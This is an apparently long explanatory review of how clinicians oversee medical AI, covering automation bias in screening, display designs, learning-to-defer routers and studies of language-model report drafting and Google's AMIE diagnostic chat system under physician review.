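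Participants also found the forced versions more complex, and they tended to give the lowest ratings for liking and trust to the designs with which they did best when the advice was wrong. In breast screening, a 30-second wait could double the time it takes to read a mammogram. Radiologists have years of training that these participants lacked, so the effects may differ in size for them.

Later studies with clinicians are promising but small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a "judicial" display that gives evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In an experiment with 10 people, it improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the software. Another display, tested with 16 people, showed similar past cases instead of highlighting parts of the image and improved accuracy, particularly among specialists. Both displays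 make people compare alternatives, which presumably takes longer than glancing at a highlighted area.

### A lower threshold

If readers dismiss false marks more easily than they find unmarked cancers, it makes sense to let the software mark more. Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to choose thresholds that limit misses without adding marks. For any given version of the software, these aims conflict because lowering the threshold adds marks, so achieving both requires better software.

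Checking the extra marks takes time. In the Nottingham test, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Some of that difference may be because the breasts with more marks were more complicated to read.

False alarms could also make readers less willing to accept correct ones. Moving from Transpara's strictest listed threshold to its loosest raises sensitivity from 80.8% to 97.4%, but produces about ten times as many false alarms. If readers accept 95% of correct alarms and catch 39% of the cancers the software misses, the formula gives 84% of cancers detected at the strict threshold and 94% at the loose one. This gain would disappear if the extra false alarms caused acceptance to fall to 85%.

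Such a fall is quite possible. Radiologists dismissed nearly all the marks from the old computer-aided detection programs, and arbitrators overruled many correct flags from Google's software. A lower threshold also suits experienced readers better than beginners, who ordered more scans in response to false marks in the aneurysm study.

### Explanations and heat maps

Many products show why they flagged something, usually with a heat map that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. If the colour falls on a skin fold instead of a mass, the radiologist has a reason to reject the advice.

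Pesapane's team obtained the most encouraging result. When the advice came first, radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of readings without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When it came second, heat maps reduced the rate from 33.9% to 17.2%. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first.

Besides the small number of radiologists, the study's design gives two reasons to be careful with this result. The heat maps appeared only in the third and last session, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the software's recommendations by hand. If the heat maps still reflected the original analysis, they might have contradicted the altered advice, making it easier to spot. When software makes a real mistake, its heat map comes from the same faulty analysis and may look convincing.

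In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and radiography students looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. They saw the software's heat maps and then its diagnosis. The software made real errors and was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved participants' accuracy when the software was right, but not when it was wrong.

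Buçinca and colleagues' participants did even worse, with only 8% correct when wrong advice came with an explanation. The researchers suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't examine its content. This seems a good account of why explanations can fail, since checking each one takes effort and most of the advice is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports mixed evidence for heat maps. If readers only glance at them, heat maps add little time but probably also offer little protection against wrong advice.

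### Showing how sure the software is

In RSNA's *ai bias may impair accuracy*, Thomas Dratsch recommends displaying uncertainty by showing the probability of each output. He says that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can also help.

Experiments so far give limited support to the idea that telling people how confident or reliable the AI is helps them notice its errors. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Rainey and colleagues' participants also saw a percentage with each diagnosis, and wrong advice still misled them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

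A confidence figure can help only if it is lower when the software is wrong. Missed cancers are a further difficulty because many displays attach a score to each mark, so a cancer without a mark has no score to make the reader suspicious. A score for the whole examination is available even when nothing is marked, but for a missed cancer it may well be low, which looks like a reason to move on.

A percentage takes hardly any time to read, so it adds the least work of these remedies, but it may make clinicians less likely to accept advice that is correct but uncertain. Another option is to show advice only when it is likely to help. Gommers told RSNA that her team hopes to make this possible, though it would require a reliable way to predict which cases would benefit.

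### The effort of overriding

Disagreeing with software can be harder than agreeing with it, even when both take one click. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

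Some researchers recommend that clinicians give a written reason whenever they override the software, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note. This could stop clinicians from carelessly dismissing correct flags, but it also makes wrong flags more work to reject. Asking for a short reason whether clinicians accept or override the software would be fairer, but would add time to every case.

None of these imaging experiments varied how much effort it took to override the AI, so we can only guess how that effort affects radiologists. Better evidence comes from another profession, where people often overrode a computer even though they needed a supervisor's permission.

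### Call screeners who overrode a faulty score

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score risk from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, the report carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

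The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. Many scores were close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, which let them compare the score that workers saw with the one workers should have seen.

Workers sent 66% of all reports with a mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, even though this took an extra step. But they also overrode about a third of all mandatory labels, so they may not have recognised each of those errors. The modest gap between 66% and 57% is better evidence that they detected mistakes.

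They did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good. Among the families investigated, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

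This is almost the reverse of the Nottingham result, where readers coped well with false marks but overlooked what the software had missed. The workers did take the tool into account, since their decisions followed its risk estimates more closely after it was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers had heard the call or its details, and they had time to look through the original records, which contained the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score.

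The first of these is the hardest to reproduce in radiology. At the hotline, the tool had received wrong information, and the workers could see the right information. When a cancer is faint, the radiologist and the software usually have the same image, so the radiologist may have no better evidence. A clinic can help by giving radiologists information the software doesn't use, such as earlier mammograms (if the product ignores them) or a note that the woman has felt a lump. It also has to give them enough time to use it, which reduces the saving that justified the software.

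De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test these explanations separately, because they studied events after the fact. They also judged most decisions against the tool's corrected score, which is only a prediction. Their study doesn't show whether workers hired after the tool arrived would catch the same errors. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, raises a similar concern in her editorial on the Nottingham study. She asks for particular care in preparing trainees, who may never have read mammograms without the software's marks.

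## How can a system decide which cases to give to a person?

Changing the display still leaves the radiologist with every case to read. A designer can instead give people only the cases where their judgement is likely to improve the result, and leave the rest to the software. Researchers use "deferral" to mean a system's choice to pass a case to a person, and "router" or "rejector" to mean the part that makes the choice.

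The simplest method is a confidence cut-off. The software estimates how likely its own answer is to be right, and a person gets the case if the estimate falls below, say, 90%. This is easy to build and explain, but it ignores how well the person would do on the case. A case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for the radiologist, and the radiologist may do better than the software on some cases where its estimate is fairly high.

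### Comparing the person with the machine

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the person into the calculation. In their notation, x is what the machine sees, y is the correct answer, h(x) is the machine's answer and m is the person's. The router r(x) is 0 if the machine decides the case and 1 if the person does. The aim is to minimise the expected cost:

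L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(m, y) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here ℓ is the loss from the machine's answer and ℓ_exp is the loss from the person's. The terms in curly brackets make each case count only the loss from whoever decided it, and E averages over all cases.

Suppose that every error costs 1 and that asking the person adds c(x), mostly for their time. On a given case, the machine's expected cost is 1 − P(machine right) and the person's is 1 − P(person right) + c(x). The system should therefore defer when

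P(person right) − c(x) > P(machine right)

A system can use a confidence cut-off, giving the person every case where its own confidence falls below a fixed level. This is the best rule only if the person is about equally reliable on every case.

The table applies both rules to three invented mammograms. Asking a person counts as 0.02 of an error, so a programme would accept 50 extra readings to avoid one error.

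| Mammogram | Machine right | Person right | Person right, less the cost of asking | Choice by comparison | Choice by 90% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth lump | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | Machine | Machine |
| Faint shadow | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | Machine | Person |
| Surgical scar | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | Person | Machine |

The cut-off sends the faint shadow to a radiologist who is hardly better than the software at reading it. It also leaves the scar to the software, although the radiologist can read about the operation in the woman's notes. Over the three mammograms, the expected loss is 0.35 with the comparison and 0.39 with the cut-off.

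This simple version of the rule leaves the most doubtful mammogram to a machine, which may seem odd. In a clinic, the sensible response to a faint shadow might be another test, but the rule doesn't include that option.

The router also has to choose before the person has given an opinion, so it can only predict how well they will do, using records of past decisions with known outcomes. For example, it might learn that radiologists do well when surgical clips are visible, even though it has no access to the notes.

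### When a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm

The assumption that all errors are equally serious is a poor one in screening. Suppose 20 of 1,000 mammograms with smooth lumps show cancer. The software makes 10 errors, as in the table, of which six are missed cancers and four are false alarms. The radiologist makes 20 errors, of which two are missed cancers and 18 are false alarms.

If a missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms, the software's errors add up to 6 × 20 + 4 = 124. The radiologist's errors add up to 2 × 20 + 18 = 58, or 78 with the 20 added for the 1,000 readings. Deferral is now the better choice, although the radiologist makes twice as many errors. It is better whenever a missed cancer counts for more than 8.5 false alarms.

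The software's threshold for flagging cancer also affects the balance between missed cancers and false alarms, so it should be set together with the rule for deferring cases to a person. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer. A study that judges a deferral system by accuracy alone implicitly treats the two errors as equally bad.

### Training the machine and the router together

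To learn the comparison from data, Mozannar and Sontag add one more possible answer to the list of diagnoses: give the case to the person. For each training example, the system minimises

−log p(correct diagnosis) − 1{m = y} · log p(give to the person)

where p is the probability the system assigns to each answer. The first term rewards the correct diagnosis. The second rewards deferral, but only on examples that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution to this training problem follows the comparison rule. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent that solution, which a real one may not be.

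A system can fail if it trains the model first and then compares separate estimates of the model's and the person's reliability, though this approach might seem simpler. In a toy example, most patients belong to a group that only the person can sort correctly, and a smaller group is easy enough for a simple model. A model trained on all the patients compromises between the groups and may sort neither correctly. Training it together with the router, which assigns the cases, lets it leave the larger group to the person and concentrate on the smaller one.

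A machine that trains this way could be very bad at the cases it normally passes to a person, so a clinic couldn't safely run it without the people who read those cases. It therefore depends on people far more than a system that only requires someone to press a button. The chest X-ray tests used simulated experts, though, so the evidence in 2020 didn't yet show how such a system would perform in a clinic.

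### Referral in breast screening

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler scheme on old mammograms from the German screening programme. Their decision-referral system has two thresholds. The software clears mammograms that score below the lower one and flags those above the upper one, while a radiologist decides the rest without seeing the software's result. The team chose thresholds that gave good results for the software and radiologist together, so the radiologist's record influenced the choice.

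The main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had played no part in the software's development.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the mammograms it was most confident about, so using both together could outperform either alone. The software correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations without referring them to a radiologist.

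Leibig and colleagues combined the software's output with decisions that radiologists had already made, so the study can't show how radiologists would read under this scheme, when they get only the harder cases. The test also included only cancers that screening had found, so the software could neither improve its results by flagging a cancer that both original readers had missed nor worsen them by clearing it. Vara, which employed several of the researchers, funded the study. PRAIM later used Vara's software for its "normal" tags and alerts, but radiologists there still read every mammogram, as Eisemann and colleagues describe.

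A year later, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues proposed CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow) in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. The system learns when to use an existing AI model's opinion and when to leave the case to clinicians. In one scenario with British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers. Google DeepMind (2023) called these medical settings hypothetical, since this result too was calculated from old records.

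### A person with guidance as a third option

In these systems, either the machine or the person decides. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, in which a radiologist decides after seeing the software's output. The router is meant to show that output only where it is likely to help, because it can also mislead. The software stays fixed, which would suit a hospital that has bought a product it can't retrain.

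One study looked at 14 pathologies, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, in 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| Software alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with guidance | 92.3% |
| Classic deferral, software or radiologist | 92.0% |
| Deferral with guidance as a third option | 97.5% |

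The three-option router made about a third as many errors as the best baseline while deferring 38.2% of cases. Classic deferral did no better than the software alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a fairly small dataset.

A case here is one pathology on one X-ray, so if 38.2% of cases are given to a radiologist, that is an average of about five of the 14 pathologies per image. Unless those cases cluster on a few X-rays, the radiologist would still have to open nearly every image, and the time saved would be much less than 62%.

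The "radiologist" in the table also combines the answers of several people. Up to 10 radiologists had read each X-ray, with different groups reading different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers. A pool often makes fewer errors than its individual members, but in a hospital the case goes to whoever is on duty, who may make more errors than the table shows. A router trained on the pooled answers can't learn that one radiologist is especially good at fractures.

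Two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, gave similar results, with the three-option router reaching 98.8% and 96.9% accuracy. Classic deferral did beat the baselines there, at 95.0% and 95.3%. But neither dataset contains readings with AI assistance, so the researchers simulated both the software and the guided radiologist by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a set rate for each pathology. The router could exploit these simulated differences, but the simulation doesn't show how a real radiologist would respond to advice about a particular X-ray.

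### Could the pathology's name be enough?

Sun and colleagues also tested a router that received only the pathology's name, without the X-ray or the software's output, and it also reached 97.5%. A router like this can only apply a fixed policy, such as always leaving fractures to the software and fluid around the lungs to the radiologist. Its accuracy can't exceed that of looking up the best option for each of the 14 pathologies.

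The first case is a choice between the software and the unaided radiologist, whose average error rates are 8.0% and 8.1%. If the better of the two for each pathology were wrong only 2.5% of the time on average, the worse would have to be wrong 13.6% of the time, because the two rates must still add up to 16.1%. The software and the radiologist would then differ by about 11 percentage points on a typical pathology but almost tie overall. This is possible, but classic deferral could then have reached about 97.5% accuracy with the same policy, and it reached only 92.0%.

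Guidance doesn't easily explain the difference. On nearly all the pathologies, the guided readers' accuracy was between the software's and the unaided radiologist's, so guidance could have been the best option for only one or two. For two pathologies alone to raise the average by 5.5 points, guided readers would have to be nearly 40 points more accurate than the software on each.

Overfitting isn't a convincing explanation for classic deferral's failure either, because a policy for 14 pathologies requires only 14 choices and the dataset has more than 4,500 answers. The 20 repeated runs add little evidence, because they all used the same 324 X-rays.

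A router given only the name could plausibly beat the baselines modestly, but 97.5% is hard to reconcile with the other figures. A mistake in dividing or scoring the data could produce that figure, though there is no direct evidence of one. The dataset is public, so another team could check the result with a table of 14 rows. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence for deferral with guidance.

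### When do a person and a machine do better together?

Guidance is worth offering if a person with a machine does better than either would alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues at MIT found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people had outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people.

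Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues ran an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but the predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both were based largely on the same image. Agarwal's team concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the software alone.

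This is almost the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found, though the data may well be the same. A related paper, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, also used 324 patient cases, from Stanford University's healthcare system. The disagreement is another reason to check the 97.5% figure.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out formal conditions for a gain. They consider a person who gives an answer, sees the machine's and then makes a final decision. If the person never abandons an answer on which both agree, only disagreements matter, and the arithmetic is simple:

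joint accuracy − machine's accuracy = share of good overrides − share of bad overrides

joint accuracy − person's accuracy = share of good switches − share of bad switches

When a person disagrees with the machine, they can override it by keeping their own answer or switch to the machine's. To do better than either the person or the machine alone, the person has to make more good overrides than bad ones and more good switches than bad ones.

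Two of their seven clinical datasets show the difference:

| | Knee MRI | Bowel lesions on video |
|---|---|---|
| Good overrides | 202 | 954 |
| Bad overrides | 238 | 251 |
| Good switches | 46 | 827 |
| Bad switches | 21 | 540 |
| Person's accuracy alone | 76% | 77% |
| Machine's accuracy alone | 80% | 73% |
| Joint accuracy | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans gained a little from the machine but would have done better to accept all its answers. The endoscopists assessing bowel lesions were good at telling when to disagree. (They also sometimes abandoned answers on which both agreed, which the two equations leave out.)

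Only three of the seven datasets showed a joint gain, and in all three, people alone were slightly more accurate than the machine. In the other four, the machine was more accurate, and people overrode it wrongly more often than rightly. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", and it fits the pattern in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. A hospital could therefore buy better software and lose the joint gain, although overall accuracy might still rise.

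A hospital can use these conditions to decide what to count, but not to predict whether its radiologists will override the machine well. Another limitation is that the machine was simulated in five of the seven datasets.

Routing has its own limit, because it picks one opinion and discards the other party's information. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give an example in which four equally likely diagnoses depend on two yes-or-no facts. The machine has only the first fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor has only the second, from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities and will be right half the time. A router that picks either the machine or the doctor will also be right half the time, whatever rule it uses, while someone with both facts would always be right.

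Pugnana and colleagues suggest that the system should sometimes ask the person for information instead of a decision. It would ask where the expected improvement is largest, up to a fixed number of questions. This could make good use of what clinicians know, but the machine would give the final answer, so clinicians would have no control over the decision unless they could also reject that answer.

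### Cases that never reach a person

With any of these routers, the designer decides in advance which kinds of case no person will judge. Deferral can therefore provide built-in oversight only for the cases that people receive.

The usual defence of sending people only some cases is that they don't judge every case well when they review them all, partly because of automation bias. If a router sends people the cases where they help most, fewer patients will suffer errors overall. This is a good argument, but it depends on the router's estimates being right for the cases it keeps, which nobody routinely checks.

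A lower average error can also hide a higher error for some patients, and medical AI is often less reliable for some groups. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train separate models for groups defined by, for example, sex, age or race, and a router that can use these models, a clinician or a combination. The system uses group labels in training but doesn't need them for a new patient. Zhang and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload than with methods that handle fairness and deferral separately.

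A programme can also send a random sample of the cleared cases to a reader, but it takes many readings to learn much this way. At the rate in the earlier example of 10,000 women (three cancers in 5,700 low-score mammograms), readers would have to check about 19,000 such mammograms for the sample to include ten cancers, and they might miss some of those.

### Readers who change after the router is trained

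Routing changes the mix of cases people see, which may change how accurately they read them, but the comparison rule relies on a single measurement of their accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three routers on chest X-rays, where collapsed lungs made up about 3% of the training images. When the routers deferred 10% of all cases, they sent people 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

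The researchers then asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of them correctly. The figure was 72% when half the galaxies were smooth and 79% when a tenth were, even though all the images came from the same collection. This may be because people start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row.

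This result is the reverse of the effect Wolfe described, in which people miss rare things more often. Radiologists are trained, and looking for a collapsed lung isn't much like sorting galaxies, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger in a clinic. Either would be a problem for the router. In the surgical scar example, the machine would become the better choice if the radiologist's accuracy fell from 98% to 94%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest either telling readers that the cases they receive may be unevenly mixed, which takes almost no effort, or designing the router to account for the effect.

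People's accuracy also changes over a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Instead of treating a person's probability of being right as fixed, they let it vary over time and update it from the person's recent results.

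They tested this on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and partly recovered after a break. The chance that an X-ray with a given disease got a higher score than one without it rose from 0.79 with an ordinary router to 0.84 with one that allowed for the time of day. They had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain with real radiologists could be smaller.

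The router can measure a reader's performance only on the cases it defers to them. If it estimates that someone is tired and stops sending them cases, it cannot detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the records to monitor individual staff, and say that experts should remain able to override the system. A radiologist can override the router only on cases they know about, so the hospital would also have to let them see the cases it did not defer.

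## What changes when the system writes the report or questions the patient?

Systems that mark images or route cases answer narrow questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. A large language model, which learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, can draft a whole radiology report or hold a conversation with a patient, so the clinician then has a page of prose to check.

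A written report contains many claims. Suppose a draft report on a chest X-ray contains ten statements, about heart size, the position of a feeding tube and so on, and each is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 18% of drafts will contain at least one (1 − 0.98^10). To find an error, the radiologist has to compare all ten statements with the image, because a wrong statement usually reads as smoothly as the others.

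Omissions are harder to find than wrong statements. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, points out that the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. A radiologist has to search the whole image to find a nodule that the draft leaves out, just as they would to find a cancer that the software hasn't marked. The draft also lets radiologists who would have searched first and dictated afterwards start with a finished account and decide what to change.

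Checking still removes many errors. The same review cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people corrected speech-recognition notes. But doctors who check a dictated note presumably remember what they said, while radiologists have no such memory of a report that software wrote from the image.

### Drafted radiology reports

The best evidence from everyday hospital work comes from Northwestern University. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that drafts reports on all plain X-rays at a 12-hospital health system. The model uses the images, one earlier examination, basic clinical details and the radiologist's name, and usually finishes within seconds. The radiologist opens the draft through a template in the ordinary reporting software, then edits and signs it.

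Radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds to document an X-ray with a draft from the model, compared with 189.2 seconds for similar X-rays before they started using it. With the margin of error, the saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Colleagues who didn't use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. However, radiologists may have saved time by dictating less or by looking at the image less, and the logs don't record the two separately.

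Huang and colleagues counted the words that radiologists added, deleted or replaced in AI-written drafts. The median was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. The count includes both factual corrections and changes of style, so it shows that radiologists edited the drafts but not how many errors they removed.

Other radiologists rated the clinical accuracy of 800 signed reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference between the two groups. This is reassuring about common errors, but if one report in 100 contained a critical mistake, the sample would include only about eight, too few to show whether drafts make such mistakes more or less frequent.

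*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-drafted reports with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported on each patient separately, one with a draft and one without. Those with drafts took 121 seconds on average, compared with 148 for those without, and experts scored their reports higher for quality (4.36 compared with 4.12). The scores also varied less, which suggests that the drafts helped most with the weakest reports. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports, using both versions for each patient. An ordinary department would have only one version, so more errors might survive there.

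AI may save more time on scans that need longer reports. Carey reports in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* that Northwestern researchers found drafts raised reporting efficiency by nearly a quarter across 52,230 CT studies. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years' experience reported 30 MRI scans in 28 minutes with AI and 43 minutes without it. Readers in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) estimated that each CT scan took them 13 minutes with a draft and 26 without, and the researchers say that accuracy and safety need separate study.

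Drafts can also help radiologists spot findings they might otherwise miss. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a test in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays. The drafts saved them 14 seconds per image and increased their sensitivity for certain findings.

Some unedited AI drafts are already close to the standard of radiologists' own reports. In a large chest X-ray study summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, raters accepted AI reports in 70.5% of evaluations and radiologists' reports in 73.3%. They noted a missed finding in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively, so a radiologist checking such drafts still has many omissions to catch.

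A quick check of an AI-written report may miss errors. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), one radiologist compared 100 AI reports with the X-rays, spending a median of 24.5 seconds on each, and judged that eight contained clinically significant errors. Two weeks later, the same radiologist checked the reports again with a step-by-step record of the model's reasoning about each part of the image. The radiologist found errors in the same eight reports and three others, but the median time rose to 42.5 seconds.

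If those three were real errors, the first check missed more than a quarter of the reports with errors. The record of the model's reasoning may have helped, but a second look and the extra time could have had the same effect. Eighteen more seconds per report would cancel more than half of the 29 seconds that drafts saved at Northwestern.

### An interview without advice

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that questions patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called g-AMIE (the "g" stands for guardrails). It takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient.

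g-AMIE first asks about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation, invites the patient to correct the summary and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. Before each reply goes out, a second program checks whether it contains advice and can rewrite it up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

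After the chat, g-AMIE writes a note in the standard SOAP format: what the patient reported (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews all this in the "clinician cockpit", an interface Google designed with 10 physicians, which shows the transcript, note and message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. Until then, the patient receives no diagnosis or plan.

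This design comes close to passing all four tests for built-in oversight. No advice reaches the patient until a physician acts, the physician can refuse the draft, and Google tested the system and the reviewers together, though only in simulation. The design is weakest at giving the physician an independent basis for judgment. The transcript gives the patient's own words, but only in answer to the questions g-AMIE asked. To ask anything else, the physician has to request a follow-up consultation. Some reviewers complained that the interface gave them too little freedom to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care.

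### How well did the physicians' review work?

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice and write a note and a message. Experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

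| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The last row is the most interesting for the design of oversight. Reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The panel also judged that the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

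Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons for caution. A list of diagnoses that starts out very good has more room to get worse than to improve, so some decline could occur by chance. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they and the panel may have had different clinics in mind when deciding what makes a good plan. Some useful edits, such as advice on when to seek urgent help, are hard to score.

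Reviewers consistently corrected factual errors in the notes. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note made an inflamed gallbladder look less likely than it was. A physician who read only the note would have had no reason to object. Physicians can find such omissions if they read the transcript.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text chat. But the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study, and typing to a patient is probably slower than talking. Reviewers found the work demanding, and they took slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were wordier.

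The comparison is weak evidence of how clinicians perform in practice, because Google had designed the workflow around the AI and physicians don't normally have to hold back their advice while taking a history. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### One hundred patients in Boston

AMIE has since questioned real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment.

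This version had more freedom than g-AMIE. At the end of the chat, it told patients about possible diagnoses, worded as things to discuss with their doctor, without a physician approving the wording first. A physician supervised each chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI was causing the patient significant distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The supervisor was on the loop for the conversation, and the doctor at the appointment was in the loop for diagnosis and treatment.

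Supervisors didn't have to stop any of the 100 chats. They commented in three, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. With only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also fairly low-risk, since clinic staff had ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, and put it first for 55. Physicians who rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing their source found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

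AMIE may have scored as correct in some cases because the doctor had accepted its suggestion. The doctors received the transcript, including AMIE's possible diagnoses, before the appointment. In 57% of the surveys from doctors who had reviewed it, they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test.

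In 16 of 60 surveys, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or its summary. Staff had to email the documents, which sometimes took a while to arrive. These appointments went ahead anyway, whereas an unread case in the clinician cockpit would hold up the patient's message.

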